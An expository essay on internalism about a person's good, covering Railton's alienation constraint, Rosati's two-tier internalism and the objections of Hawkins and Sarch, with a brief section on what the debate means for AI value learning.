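# Must a person's good be something she can care about? Internalism about well-being and its bearing on value learning

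## A person's good, and the thought that it cannot be alien to her

Internalism about a person's good is the view that something can be good for her only if it is suitably connected to what she cares about or could care about. Caring about something, in this sense, means having any favourable attitude to it, such as wanting it, liking it or being glad of it, whether or not the attitude moves her to act. Many philosophers of well-being accept the view in some form, though they disagree about how to state the connection. Others reject it because they think some things benefit people who have no interest in them.

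### The concept of a person's good

A person's good is whatever is non-instrumentally good for her, meaning good for her in itself and not merely as a means to something else. A dental filling is good for most patients only because it prevents toothache. Friendship and pleasure are the usual examples of things good for people in their own right. Philosophers also use "well-being", "welfare" and "prudential value" for the same thing.

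Moral goodness is different from what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of someone who donates money to a development charity. Her gift may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people it helps. Whether giving is good for her remains an open question, and even if it is, calling it good for her does not mean the same thing as calling it morally good.

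A person's good also differs from what philosophers call goodness simpliciter, which a thing can have without being good for anyone in particular. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* entry, traditional utilitarians appealed to goodness simpliciter.

Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of value here. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate notion. He thought that someone who calls pleasure good for her can mean only that the pleasure she gets is good or that her getting it is good. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two imaginary worlds, one containing only a Vermeer and the other only a person whose life goes well for her. On Moore's analysis, both worlds have the same impersonal sort of value,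 which leaves out the fact that somebody benefits in the second. This reply does not establish that every good is good for someone. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, counts it among the fundamental questions of value theory whether final value is of one kind, the other, or both. Internalists need only the weaker claim that some things are good for someone, because their requirement concerns the relation between a good and the person whose good it is.

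### Three families of theory

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted accounts of what a person's good consists in under three headings.

Hedonists hold that a person's good consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured each pleasure by its duration and intensity.

Desire theorists hold that what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants, and that her life goes worse when she wants something that does not come about. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) explains that, on the standard versions, what she wants only has to happen; she need not feel any satisfaction. Economists did much to spread the theory, because a person's choices can reveal her preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure.

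Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Some, following Aristotle, explain the list by saying that its items perfect human nature. Others claim only that each item, in its own way, makes a life go better.

Robert Nozick's experience machine helps to distinguish the three theories. Suppose the machine gives a woman the delightful experience of writing a great novel, while she actually writes nothing. A hedonist has to say that she is doing well. A desire theorist can deny this, since the woman wanted to write the novel, not to have the experience of writing it. An objective-list theorist who counts achievement as a good will also find something missing, because achievement would have been good for her even if she had never wanted it.

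Of the three theories, the desire theory most plainly makes a person's attitudes decide what is good for her, and Heathwood treats it as the archetype of subjectivism about well-being. Objective-list theorists deny that her attitudes have this role. Hedonism is harder to place. If pleasure is a sensation with a distinctive feel, a person's good depends on her sensations, regardless of what she thinks of them. But if a sensation counts as a pleasure only because she likes it or wants it to continue, her attitudes do decide what is good for her.

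### Railton's remark and the case of Samia

The standard source for the intuition behind internalism is a passage in Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Railton wrote that nothing can be intrinsically valuable for a person unless it is connected with things that he would find, to some extent, "compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware". A view on which someone's good could leave that person entirely cold was, he thought, "an intolerably alienated conception" of it. Kelley, in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, calls the passage canonical. The idea now has several names, including the alienation constraint and the resonance constraint.

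Railton said the remark seemed to him to capture an important feature of the concept of intrinsic value. Heathwood suspects that many people likewise accept it simply because it seems right. Support for it therefore depends a good deal on cases, and Hawkins (2019) gives a clear one in *Internalism and Prudential Value*.

Samia writes for a newspaper. Various people claim that being a writer is intrinsically good for her now, as she is. Hawkins takes away the possible grounds for this claim one at a time. Writing gives Samia no pleasure. It also doesn't make her happy in the less immediate way that a hard project can, because it leaves her depressed and drained. Some people persevere with work that suits them badly because they think it has value, but Samia sees no value in writing. She does it only because it is the job she has and she must make a living. Hawkins thinks it is then incredibly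 hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her.

Writing is still good for Samia as a means, because she earns her living by it. The verdict also concerns only the present. Hawkins contrasts Samia with Maria, a gifted beginner who would flourish as a writer if she could endure the excruciating first years. It is good for Maria to keep going even though she has no favourable response to writing yet, but only because this leads to goods she will have later. Samia's case also cannot show which favourable attitudes she would need, because she lacks all of them.

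An objective-list theorist might add that he can easily concede the example of writing. If Samia were indifferent to knowledge, or to her friends, he could insist that these things were still good for her and that she was failing to appreciate them. Hawkins does not claim to refute him. She offers no direct argument for internalism, and she concedes that intuitions on the matter seem irreconcilably divided.

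Railton's wording is also loose. Fanciullo points out in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that it commits us to little more than some connection between a person's good and what engages her. It leaves open, for one thing, which attitudes count. Dale Dorsey, whose view Kelley sets out, thinks that the person must value the thing. A recovering addict may desire a drug without valuing it, and Dorsey finds it alienating to call the drug good for her when taking it conflicts with her values. Fanciullo objects that infants, cats and dogs seem incapable of valuing anything, yet some things are surely good for them. He prefers a less demanding attitude, finding the thing attractive. The phrase "rational and aware" also causes trouble, because it brings in attitudes that the person may not have. Connie Rosati's two-tier internalism, which Hawkins regards as the most influential rival to her own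 formulation, deals with this by adding a requirement on what the person cares about in her ordinary clear-headed moments.

### Existence internalism and judgement internalism

Philosophers use the word "internalism" for two theses that are easily confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, Stephen Darwall named them existence internalism and judgement internalism in 1983. Existence internalism is a claim about the nature of value. It holds that if something is good for a person, then she does or could care about it. Judgement internalism is a claim about what it takes to make a value judgement. It holds that a person genuinely judges something good only if she has some disposition to act accordingly. Internalism about a person's good is a form of existence internalism.

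A character in Kelley's article shows how far the two can come apart. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to marry happily, love her children, become an expert pianist and keep many friends, and she dies painlessly at 85 with her loved ones around her. Since Felicity never judges that any of this is good for her, judgement internalism has no application to it. Existence internalists can still agree with nearly everyone else that much of it was good for her, because she cared about it. (Kelley's own target is Dorsey's theory, on which a thing is good for a person only if she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is.)

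The converse combination is also consistent. An objective-list theorist could accept that anyone who sincerely judges that knowledge is good for her will be somewhat inclined to pursue it, yet hold that knowledge is just as good for a man who never makes that judgement and never could care about it. This theorist would accept judgement internalism but reject existence internalism. The two are perhaps easy to confuse because judgements about one's own good typically do have some motivating force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) entry observes.

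Moral philosophers usually state existence internalism in terms of motivation. They ask whether an agent who has an opportunity to act rightly would have some motive to take it if she were aware of the moral facts. Hawkins explains that this suits well-being badly, because talk of motivation makes sense when there is something to do, and people already have many of the things that are good for them. A woman who has a close friendship can appreciate it without striving for anything. This is why the notion of caring is broad enough to include being glad of what one has as well as wanting what one lacks.

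### A condition and a theory

Existence internalism is the view that a thing is good for a person only if she does or could care about it. This is a necessary condition on her good. A full theory would need "if and only if" in place of "only if", and would need to explain what makes the thing good.

So an internalist can consistently say that a person cares a great deal about something that does her no good, as when an addict wants her drug. A philosopher can also accept the condition without being a desire theorist. Heathwood presents internalism as support for the desire theory, since desiring a thing is a paradigm way of finding it attractive, but he calls the support indirect, and rival theorists can also appeal to internalism. Hedonists can point out, as Hawkins does, that people welcome pleasure at some involuntary level whenever they feel it, even when they are also ashamed of it.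 Objective-list theorists can add a condition to their view. Shelly Kagan found it unappealing that a person might count as extremely well-off because she had the right objective goods, even though they held no appeal for her and she was utterly miserable. He therefore considered a hybrid view on which such goods benefit her only if she enjoys them, so that enjoyment is necessary but is not all that makes her life good.

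A desire theory can violate the condition. Desires are usually about the future, so a person may want something for years, get it, know that she has it, and find no value in it. The simplest desire theory implies that she has still benefited. To avoid this result, many desire theorists appeal instead to the desires a person would have if she were better informed, and Railton himself came to define a person's good as what a fully informed version of him would want for him. Hawkins takes this change as a sign that desire theorists tacitly accept a condition like hers. That is plausible, but they could have been moved by the more modest thought that a desire based on a mistake about its object is a poor guide to anyone's good.

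### Why the question arises for machines

Designers of AI systems that act on people's behalf face a practical version of the same choice. In value learning, an AI system infers what to aim at from people's choices, judgements or statements, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers fixed beforehand. Such a system must be guided either by people's present wishes or by some corrected version of them. In an example of Heathwood's, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. A system that acts on this wish alone will serve him the pie, while one that acts on what he would want if he knew the facts will probably keep it from him. This correction is slight and perhaps unnecessary, because he also wants not to feel sick, and a system that knew about the allergy could refuse him the pie by weighing that wish against the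 other. Weighing his present wishes does not help, however, when the doubt is about what he wants for its own sake and all things considered. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would correct people's wishes much more. A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more as they wished to be, where those wishes agree. The further such wishes are from people's present ones, the less reason there is to assume that people would care about getting what the system gave them.

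## The condition stated: caring, and caring about caring

Connie Rosati set out two-tier internalism in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). She started from the thought that a person's good must not be alien to her, stated it precisely, and revised the statement when it wrongly let things in or kept them out. Two-tier internalism is her fourth attempt. In *Internalism about a person's good* (2010), Sarch argues that nobody should believe any version of internalism, but he agrees with Rosati that this version states the idea best.

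### Simple internalism and strict internalism

Rosati begins with the least demanding version, simple internalism, which requires only that a person, A, be capable of caring about a thing, X, if X is to be good for her. A counts as capable, no matter what would have to happen to her first, if she would care about X under some conditions or other or, as philosophers often put it, if there is a possible world in which she cares about it.

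This test is very easy to pass, because hypnosis, brain surgery or years of indoctrination could make a person care about almost anything. Sarch imagines someone who could not care about making money unless he had first had a lobotomy. He does care about money in the possible world where he has had the operation, so simple internalism is consistent with making money being good for him as he is now. Some operation would presumably also give a passion for writing to Samia, the indifferent newspaper writer in Hawkins's example. An internalist who wants to deny that writing is good for Samia therefore cannot rely on simple internalism. Sarch thinks that every theory of well-being is consistent with it.

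One might object that this use of "capable" is too loose, since we don't call a man capable of playing the violin because he would play it well after ten years of lessons. Tightening the word leads to strict internalism, on which nothing can be good for A unless she can care about it "without any marked alteration of her present condition". This excludes the lobotomy, but also much gentler changes. Suppose a man has not slept for three nights and feels nothing at his daughter's wedding. He would have to be in a markedly different state to care about being there, so strict internalism implies that being there cannot be good for him, even if it would have meant a great deal to him after a night's sleep. Rosati objects that a person may be seriously impaired in her present condition, in which case what she cannot care about is better evidence of her impairment than of her good.

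Ignorance causes a similar problem. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind theories that appeal to full information. One ties value to what moves people or could move them. The other, the "epistemic intuition", is that the motivations a person would have if fully informed are improvements on her uninformed ones. He observes that it seems plausible to link her good to her motivations, but not to just any motivations she might have. A woman who has never heard a string quartet and assumes they are all dull may be unable to care about chamber music now, simply because she is mistaken about what it is like.

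Hawkins keeps more of the strict version than Rosati does, but her condition concerns only the goods that a person has now. If someone is aware of a thing, it is good for her at that time only if she responds favourably to it then or has a continuing favourable attitude towards it. If she is unaware of it, it is good for her only if she would respond favourably were she aware of it. Hawkins would presumably say that the wedding does the sleepless father no good in itself while he sits there unmoved, although he had every reason to get some sleep beforehand. That verdict is defensible for the afternoon itself. Hawkins thinks that no internalist condition holds for the goods a person might come to have, which she may not want in her present state, whereas Rosati wants one condition to cover both these and present goods.

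### What she would want for her actual self

Rosati allows for impairment and ignorance by turning to the attitudes a person would have in better conditions. On the version she calls stronger, X can be good for A only if A would care about X for her actual self, were she under appropriate conditions and considering her actual self's situation as someone about to step into it. The test involves both A as she is, whose good is in question, and A as she would be under the appropriate conditions, whose attitudes we consult.

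The words "for her actual self" matter because a person under the appropriate conditions may have use for different things than her actual self does. Suppose those conditions include full information. A fully informed woman has nothing left to learn, so she may see no point in studying astronomy herself. She can still want it for her actual self, who knows very little astronomy and would love studying it.

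Rosati's examination case shows another advantage of the wording. Some candidates are less likely to succeed if they care about succeeding, say because it makes them nervous. If success could be good for such a candidate only if she cared about it at the time, she would need an attitude that lowers her chances. The stronger version instead requires that she would, under the appropriate conditions, care about her actual self succeeding, so she can sit the examination without caring about the result. Under those conditions, she might well also want her actual self not to care about it.

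The well-informed counterpart must think of herself as about to step into A's situation so that she attends to how the life would go for the person living it. With nothing at stake, she might regard A with the detachment she would have towards a stranger, or want A to make some splendid sacrifice. She is less likely to do either if she expects to be A in a moment. (Hawkins traces the same device to Railton's full-information account.) The requirement doesn't remove every altruistic motive, since people about to live a life can still want to spend it on others.

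Rosati now has to say which conditions are appropriate, and there are two mistakes she must avoid. The first is to choose conditions that are themselves alien to the person. Sarch gives the example of a counterpart of himself whom a religious cult has indoctrinated. He doesn't care what this counterpart would want for him, even though the counterpart expects to take over his life. A theory that made his good depend on the counterpart's wishes would again be open to Railton's complaint about alienation. The second mistake is to let each person approve or reject conditions according to how they strike her at the moment. A drunk man may approve of conditions that he will find ridiculous in the morning, so the problem with strict internalism would recur in his approval of the conditions.

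### The two clauses

Rosati's solution is to have the person assess the conditions in a state that is better than drunkenness but still within ordinary reach, which she calls "ordinary optimal conditions." A person in this state is awake, free of drugs and hypnosis, thinking calmly and rationally, and not overlooking any readily available information. In explaining this idea, Hawkins also excludes delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression, and says that most of us are in ordinary optimal conditions most of the time.

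The standard is modest. In particular, readily available information is far less than full information. Heathwood's man with the cherry allergy is overlooking readily available information if his test results are lying unopened on the kitchen table, but not if no doctor has tested him yet.

Two-tier internalism can now be stated. A thing X can be good for a person A only if both of the following are true:

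1. If A were under conditions C, and were considering her actual self's circumstances as someone about to take her actual self's place, A would care about X for her actual self.
2. Conditions C are such that, under ordinary optimal conditions, A would care about the facts about what she would care about for her actual self while under C.

A is the person, X is the thing whose value for her is in question, and C is whatever idealised conditions a theory of well-being treats as revealing what is good for someone. Rosati's formula does not specify these conditions. The usual choice, made in full-information accounts, is full information together with faultless reasoning. Clause 2, the endorsement condition, concerns only A, C and the wishes A would have under C. X does not appear in it, which fits Rosati's remark that two-tier internalism "most directly tests theories rather than alleged goods".

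Ruth, for example, has just retired and is wondering whether to join a choir. She has not sung since school, and at present the idea doesn't appeal to her. Let C be full information and faultless reasoning. Under C, Ruth would know what the rehearsals would be like for her, how quickly her voice would come back, and what else she would do with her Tuesday evenings. Suppose that, knowing all this and expecting to take the retired Ruth's place, she would want to sing in the choir for its own sake and not just for the company. Clause 1 is then satisfied.

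The endorsement condition is met if Ruth, on a good morning when she is rested and sober and has read the choir's leaflet, would care about what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Suppose she would. She regrets several decisions she made in ignorance, and she has often wished she could consult someone who knew how things would turn out and had her interests at heart. The endorsement condition is then met as well, so two-tier internalism allows that singing in the choir is good for Ruth, even though she isn't enthusiastic about it yet.

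Her brother Paul, like her, would want the choir for his actual self under C. But Paul understands full information to include knowing from the inside what each of the lives open to him would be like, and he thinks anyone who had been through that would have very little in common with him. When he is perfectly calm and clear-headed, he doesn't care what such a person would want for him, so full information fails the endorsement condition in his case.

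Singing may still be good for Paul, but a theory cannot establish that it is by pointing to what he would want if he were fully informed. Other conditions might do better. Perhaps Paul would care about what he would want after a term of rehearsals, and perhaps he would then want to carry on. If C can be any conditions at all, we can show that singing could not be good for him only by showing that no conditions satisfy both clauses. But if a theory fixes C in advance, Paul's indifference counts against the theory.

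Philosophers cannot settle by reflection how many people resemble Paul. In the Brown Electronic Article Review Service (BEARS), a reviewer of Rosati's earlier work calls it an empirical question whether real, ordinary people would care what their ideal adviser wanted for them, but does not pursue it. Rosati's condition is supposed to hold for everybody's good, however, so a theory that uses full information is in difficulty if even a few clear-headed people are like Paul.

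### Does the test need a further test?

Rosati uses ordinary optimal conditions to test C, but a critic may ask how ordinary optimal conditions are tested. If a person's approval of C counts only because she gives it in suitable conditions, it seems that she must also approve of those conditions under a third set, and of the third set under a fourth.

Rosati denies that this regress gets started. Ordinary optimal conditions are the best conditions normally open to people for thinking about what to care about for their own sake. People already rely on them whenever they take up such questions, so these conditions don't need the separate justification that another idealisation would. Full information is different, because nobody has ever been fully informed, and a person can sensibly wonder what a fully informed person's wishes have to do with her. It is harder to doubt the relevance of what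 she would want when awake and calm, and anyone who did doubt it would do best to think the matter over while awake and calm.

A critic might still object to an item on the list, arguing, for instance, that people see what matters to them more clearly in grief than when they are calm. If he is right, calmness is not among the best attainable conditions and should come off the list. Rosati can accept this correction without adding a third tier.

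The reply stops the regress, but it does not show that people in ordinary optimal conditions will endorse sensible things. Sarch describes a person who believes, and would still believe when calm and sober, that ten days of fasting would give her special insight into the universe and attune her wishes perfectly to her own good. She would then care about what she would want when delirious with hunger, so delirium would meet the endorsement condition. Sarch concludes that the second tier fails to pick out the appropriate conditions.

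This is a little less damaging than it looks, because two-tier internalism states only a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. Although delirium passes its test, the delirious woman's wishes need not be a guide to her good, and a theory that used them could still be false for other reasons. The problem is more serious if delirium is the only state she would endorse. Nothing could then be good for her unless she would want it while delirious, which is very hard to believe. Rosati could say that such a woman isn't thinking rationally and so isn't in ordinary optimal conditions. But the more errors Rosati excludes this way, the less ordinary those conditions become, and the more reasonably a person could ask why she should defer to herself as she would be in them.

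Sarch also mentions someone who has never thought about which conditions matter. There may be no conditions such that she cares about what she would want in them, in which case nothing would be good for her. Rosati has an easier reply here, because the endorsement condition concerns what a person *would* care about, which can mean what she would care about if someone raised the question with her. Sarch regards both cases as technical problems that further work could probably remove. His main objection is that no theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism.

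### Two ways to care about what one would want

Clause 2 requires A to care about "the facts about what A would care about for her actual self" under C. This can be read in two ways. On the general reading, she cares about whatever she would want under C, before she knows what it is. On the particular reading, she cares about the specific fact that she would want X. The difference is easy to miss because people who have the general attitude usually expect to have the particular one once they know what X is. But a dinner guest may sincerely tell her host that she will be happy with whatever he is cooking, and then be unhappy to learn that it is tripe.

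A case that Hawkins uses for another purpose shows how the two can differ. Martha suffers from recurrent bouts of serious depression. Between them she is a gifted artist, and she correctly suspects that the depressions contribute to the quality of her work. A drug would end them, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her much less creative. She could then have healthy relationships, which the depressions now rule out, and do well at other things she would find just as gratifying. Hawkins stipulates that the life with the drug is the best one open to Martha, and argues that Martha may feel no motivation to choose it even when she knows exactly what it would contain.

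Let C again be full information and faultless reasoning, and suppose that under C Martha would want her actual self to take the drug. In ordinary optimal conditions, Martha cares about what she would want if she knew everything relevant, so the endorsement condition is satisfied on the general reading. Now suppose someone tells her what she would want. She isn't glad to hear it and isn't inclined to reconsider. She takes it to show that full information would turn her into someone who no longer put her art first. The endorsement condition therefore fails on the particular reading.

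Martha might be disturbed by the news, and in everyday English we could say that she cares about it a good deal. That is not enough, because her attitude has to be favourable. The particular reading does not require her to like the thing itself, though. Another artist in her position would satisfy it if she found the life with the drug thoroughly unattractive but welcomed the information that she would want it, as a reason to think again.

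A defender of Rosati might reply that Martha is being irrational. If she cares about whatever she would want under C, and learns that she would want the drug, some of her concern should pass to the drug. Hawkins seems to assume this when she explains two-tier internalism, since she writes that a person who satisfied the endorsement condition would have some motivation to pursue the thing if she learned that her ideal self would want it. But reason requires only that Martha resolve the conflict, and she can do so by giving up the general attitude. She may decide that she was wrong to trust a fully informed version of herself on this subject, just as a patient may stop wanting to do whatever the surgeon recommends once he hears the recommendation.

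If Martha does give it up, the general reading fails too from then on. The two readings therefore differ mainly over people who have not yet found out what they would want under C. At present that is everyone, because no one can find out what she would want if fully informed. If such facts ever became readily available, a person in ordinary optimal conditions could not overlook them, and her general attitude would have to survive learning them.

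Rosati's text mostly supports the general reading. Clause 2 of the formula describes a feature of the conditions C and does not mention X, as one would expect if two-tier internalism tests theories before it tests particular goods. Hawkins also reads the clause this way. One passage suggests otherwise. Rosati, in the third of her five arguments for internalism, about the evidence a person could have that something is good for her, imagines someone who "cannot care about the fact that she would care about X under C". That is a fact about a particular thing. Perhaps Rosati did not have the distinction in mind, or assumed that a person who cares about the general facts will care about each of them as she learns it.

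Neither reading gives internalists everything they want. The general reading is easy to satisfy, but it allows something to be good for Martha even if it would repel her as soon as she knew what it was, which is close to the alienation that Railton found intolerable. The particular reading excludes that, but it also implies that the life with the drug cannot be good for Martha unless there are other conditions in which she would want it, and she would welcome the verdict she reached in them. Readers who share the judgement that this life is best for her will think this too restrictive.

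### Necessary, not sufficient

Even on the more demanding reading, a thing can satisfy both clauses and still not be good for the person. Suppose that if Samia were fully informed, she would see great value in good journalism and would want her actual self to keep writing for its own sake. Suppose too that Samia, when calm and clear-headed, cares about what she would want if fully informed, and is even rather pleased to hear that she would want this. Writing then satisfies both clauses, but when she returns to it, it leaves her as drained and indifferent as before.

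Rosati is not committed to saying that writing is good for Samia, because her condition is only necessary. But she also cannot use it to show that writing is *not* good for Samia, and Samia was supposed to be a clear case for internalists. This is why Hawkins thinks a direct condition on present responses is needed whether or not two-tier internalism succeeds.

Rosati might answer that a fully informed Samia would know how little her actual self gets from writing, and so would not want it for her. That will often be true, since an informed woman who expects to be sitting at that desk in a moment has good reason to hope for a different job. But the two clauses don't guarantee that informed people will want this. An internalist who is sure about Samia should probably accept both Rosati's condition and something like Hawkins's. Hawkins allows that there could be two constraints.

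### One set of conditions, or many

Hawkins's further objection concerns the choice of C. As she understands two-tier internalism, people in C must reliably want what is really good for them, and everyone in ordinary optimal conditions must regard C as authoritative. She doubts that any conditions meet the first requirement, since she does not trust even a fully informed and fully rational person to want the right things. Even if some conditions do meet it, people disagree about whose judgement to trust. Martha accepts one set of conditions as authoritative, and Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil, may accept another. Many people, including sober ones, defer to judgements made without full information or with some irrationality, and Hawkins thinks it would be hard to convince them all that this is a mistake. If Maud cares only about what she would want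 under her own favoured conditions, and these are not the reliable ones, the endorsement condition does not connect her with her good.

The objection assumes that the same C must serve for both Martha and Maud. But Rosati suggests at the end of her paper that there may be no single set of conditions that is correct for everyone. The formula permits this, since clause 2 mentions only A's own attitude to C. We would then test claims about each woman's good against conditions that she herself would endorse, and their disagreement would no longer be a problem.

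Rosati recognises that the suggestion points towards antirealism about a person's good. Roughly, there would be no fact about which conditions were right for a person beyond what she would endorse when thinking well by ordinary standards. Suppose that Maud, when awake, calm and aware of all readily available information, would endorse only conditions that left her religious convictions unchanged, and that in those conditions she would want no pleasure for herself. Pleasure could not then be good for her. Because the antirealist recognises no further fact about which conditions are right for Maud, a hedonist who objected to her choice could argue only that she was not thinking rationally when she made it, or that she had overlooked something she could easily have found out.

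## Five arguments for the condition, and the replies

An objective-list theorist needs a reason to accept two-tier internalism, and Rosati offers five arguments for it. She thinks that none of them is decisive alone, but that together they make a strong case. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, sets out each argument as a list of premises. He rejects all five, even though he counts an argument as successful if it establishes any version of internalism, including the very undemanding simple internalism.

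### Judgements that move people to act

Rosati begins with judgement internalism, in a version on which people's sincere judgements about their own good normally move them. She thinks that internalism about a person's good helps to explain why they do. Sarch reads her as arguing to the best explanation:

1. Judgement internalism is true, and its truth needs an explanation.
2. Noncognitivism could explain it, and so could two-tier internalism. Nobody has another explanation to offer.
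3. Noncognitivism is unacceptable.
4. So two-tier internalism is true.

Noncognitivists hold that value judgements serve at least partly to express the speaker's approval or disapproval. Since approval tends to motivate people, they can easily explain why value judgements do too. But their view has other difficulties, and it seems to imply antirealism about value. Rosati counts this implication against it, which is a little awkward because her own suggestion that the right conditions may vary from person to person also points towards antirealism.

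The argument is meant to support the second tier as well as the first. Simple internalism is too weak to explain the motivation, since a woman who would care about a thing only after a lobotomy need not be moved now by judging it good for her. But if the endorsement condition is met, she already cares about what she would want under C, so Rosati expects her judgements about her good to move her.

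Sarch replies that this explains, at best, why correct judgements motivate people. Suppose a man sincerely but wrongly judges that early retirement would be good for him. Judgement internalism implies that he will normally feel some inclination to retire. Two-tier internalism limits only what is actually good for him, and since early retirement isn't good for him, it implies nothing about his attitude to retiring. The word "normally" doesn't solve the problem, because people often make such mistakes in normal conditions.

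The man might be moved because he believes two-tier internalism. If he believes it and thinks retirement is good for him, he must also think that he would want it under conditions he trusts, and this thought might well appeal to him. But his belief would have the same effect if the theory were false, and most people are moved by their judgements about what is good for them without ever having heard of the theory.

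Rosati could answer that everyone who has the concept of a person's good grasps the connection tacitly. This would account for mistaken judgements too, but it would also mean that convinced objective-list theorists misunderstand a concept they study professionally. A more ordinary explanation is that most people want their lives to go well, so they are usually inclined to pursue what they think would make their lives go better. Sarch notes that a psychological explanation might work as well as a philosophical one, and this one seems sufficient whichever theory of well-being is true.

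### What kind of property goodness for a person is

Rosati's second argument concerns the metaphysics of value, and Sarch finds two lines of reasoning in it. One goes by elimination:

1. Goodness for a person is either a motivational property or a non-natural property of the kind that G. E. Moore believed in.
2. It is not a non-natural property.
3. If it is a motivational property, internalism is true.
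4. So internalism is true.

Sarch calls a property motivational if it would, at least in some circumstances, motivate the creature to obtain the things that have it. He borrows David Copp's account of natural properties, on which we can find out whether something has such a property only by observation and ordinary induction. Rosati cites J. L. Mackie's objections to non-natural properties, which are that they would be unlike anything else in the universe and that people would need a special faculty of intuition to detect them. Sarch says few philosophers find these objections convincing, but he grants Rosati the point.

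He rejects premise 1 because it leaves out a possibility. Philippa Foot defended an account on which the characteristic capacities and functions of our species determine what is good for us. A biologist could study these by observation, as she might study what oak trees need. But a particular person might never, under any circumstances, be attracted to what her species needs, so goodness for a person would be natural without being motivational. Rosati does discuss another view, which she finds in John McDowell and David Wiggins, on which goodness, like colour, is a property that only creatures with the right sensibility can grasp. She counts that view as internalist, so she could add it to her list, but Foot's would still be missing.

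The other line of reasoning starts from the claim that value can exist only if there are creatures that the world can affect and that can react to it. Rosati infers that goodness for a person must be a motivational property. Sarch replies that nothing would be salami if no creature could make sausages, but this doesn't show that being salami is a motivational property. He adds that nothing would be hairy if there were no creatures, in case the first example seems to depend on salami being an artefact.

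This is slightly unfair, since Rosati presumably means that value arises from things mattering to someone, and salami doesn't arise in that way. But a universe of rock could lack value because nothing in it feels anything. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a sensation with a distinctive feel agrees that there is no value without minds, but he thinks the sensation is good for whoever has it, regardless of her attitude to it. So a person's good could depend on her mind without depending on what she cares about.

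Neither argument would support more than simple internalism. Rosati claims some indirect support for the second tier, but it relies again on the action-guiding role of judgements, and she admits that this makes the argument not entirely independent of her first.

### Justifying the claim to the person herself

Rosati next asks how anyone could show a person that something was good for her. Imagine a woman who could not be brought to care about scientific knowledge under any conditions, and who concludes that it is not good for her. Rosati thinks we have no idea what evidence against her conclusion would look like. In Sarch's reconstruction:

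1. Nobody can justify the claim that X is good for A unless A can care about X.
2. If nobody can justify that claim unless A can care about X, then X cannot be good for A unless A can care about X.
3. So X cannot be good for A unless A can care about X.

The conclusion is simple internalism. Rosati then changes the example to reach the second tier. The woman would now care about scientific knowledge under conditions C, but even in ordinary optimal conditions she cannot care about the fact that she would care about it under C. Rosati again asks what could show her that she was wrong.

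Sarch objects that "justify" has two meanings here. If it means convincing A, premise 1 has some plausibility, although an objective-list theorist might well be convinced that something benefits her even if she doesn't care about it. But premise 2 is then false, because what A can be convinced of has no bearing on what is true. If "justify" means providing evidence, Sarch finds premise 2 plausible, but he thinks premise 1 merely restates simple internalism and that Rosati gives no independent reason to accept it.

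He concedes too much. If people had never evolved, nobody could have justified the claim that it rained in Kent ten million years ago, but the rain would still have fallen. So the general principle behind premise 2 is false, and some things might be good for a person even if she could never have evidence that they were.

It is also doubtful that the woman could have no evidence. An objective-list theorist would offer her the same considerations he offers everyone else. He might ask her to compare two people who are equally cheerful and equally indifferent to the truth, one of whom understands a good deal about the world while the other is wrong about nearly everything. She may think neither life is better, but he has given her something to think about that does not concern what she would want under any conditions. Anyone who denies that this could be evidence is assuming that evidence about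 a person's good must be evidence about her attitudes.

To justify something to a person can also mean giving her a reason to care about it. The argument then becomes:

1. X is good for A only if A has a reason to care about X.
2. A has a reason to care about X only if she can care about X.
3. So X is good for A only if she can care about X.

This version doesn't equivocate, but premise 2 depends on a form of internalism about reasons, the view associated with Bernard Williams. Anomaly, in *Internal Reasons and the Ought-Implies-Can Principle*, says the central question is whether all our reasons depend on our current beliefs and desires. An objective-list theorist can say that some don't. Sarch also rejects internalism about reasons, on the ground that it is incompatible with every theory of welfare, including hedonism and the desire theory. Or the objective-list theorist can accept Williams's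 view and reject premise 1. The theorist would then say that a man who cannot care about friendship has no reason to seek friends, although his life would be better if he had some. That sounds odd, but it is consistent, and someone who already separates a person's good from her attitudes may not mind separating it from her reasons too.

### "Ought" and "can"

David Velleman thinks internalism is more likely to be true of a person's good than of morality. Moral norms take no account of individual temperament, whereas a person's own good, he says, is tailored to him. Rosati takes her fourth argument from Velleman's *Is Motivation Internal to Value?*. It applies to a person's good the familiar principle that nobody ought to do what she cannot do:

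1. If X is good for A, then A prima facie ought to care about X.
2. If A prima facie ought to care about X, then A can care about X.
3. So if X is good for A, then A can care about X.

A person prima facie ought to do something if there is a consideration in favour of it that other considerations might outweigh. If I have promised to meet you for lunch, I prima facie ought to turn up on time, but if I pass a drowning child on the way, I should save the child even if it makes me late.

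Against premise 2, Sarch describes Jack, who finds Wagner's operas tedious but whose girlfriend loves them. To improve the relationship, Jack promises her that he will care more about opera, and Sarch argues that he therefore prima facie ought to. But Jack is constitutionally incapable of caring about opera under any circumstances. So a person can have a prima facie obligation to care about something he cannot care about.

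The case is not decisive, because Velleman could deny that the promise binds Jack. If a man promises to be in both Paris and Rome at noon tomorrow, he does wrong in making the promise and owes somebody an apology, but it is strange to say that at noon he is obligated to be in both cities. Jack may likewise owe his girlfriend an honest try, or an admission that he spoke too soon.

Sarch next considers "ought" in the sense of what a person ought to do all things considered. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is more widely accepted for this sense. But premise 1 is then false, since someone may have more important things to care about than a small benefit to herself.

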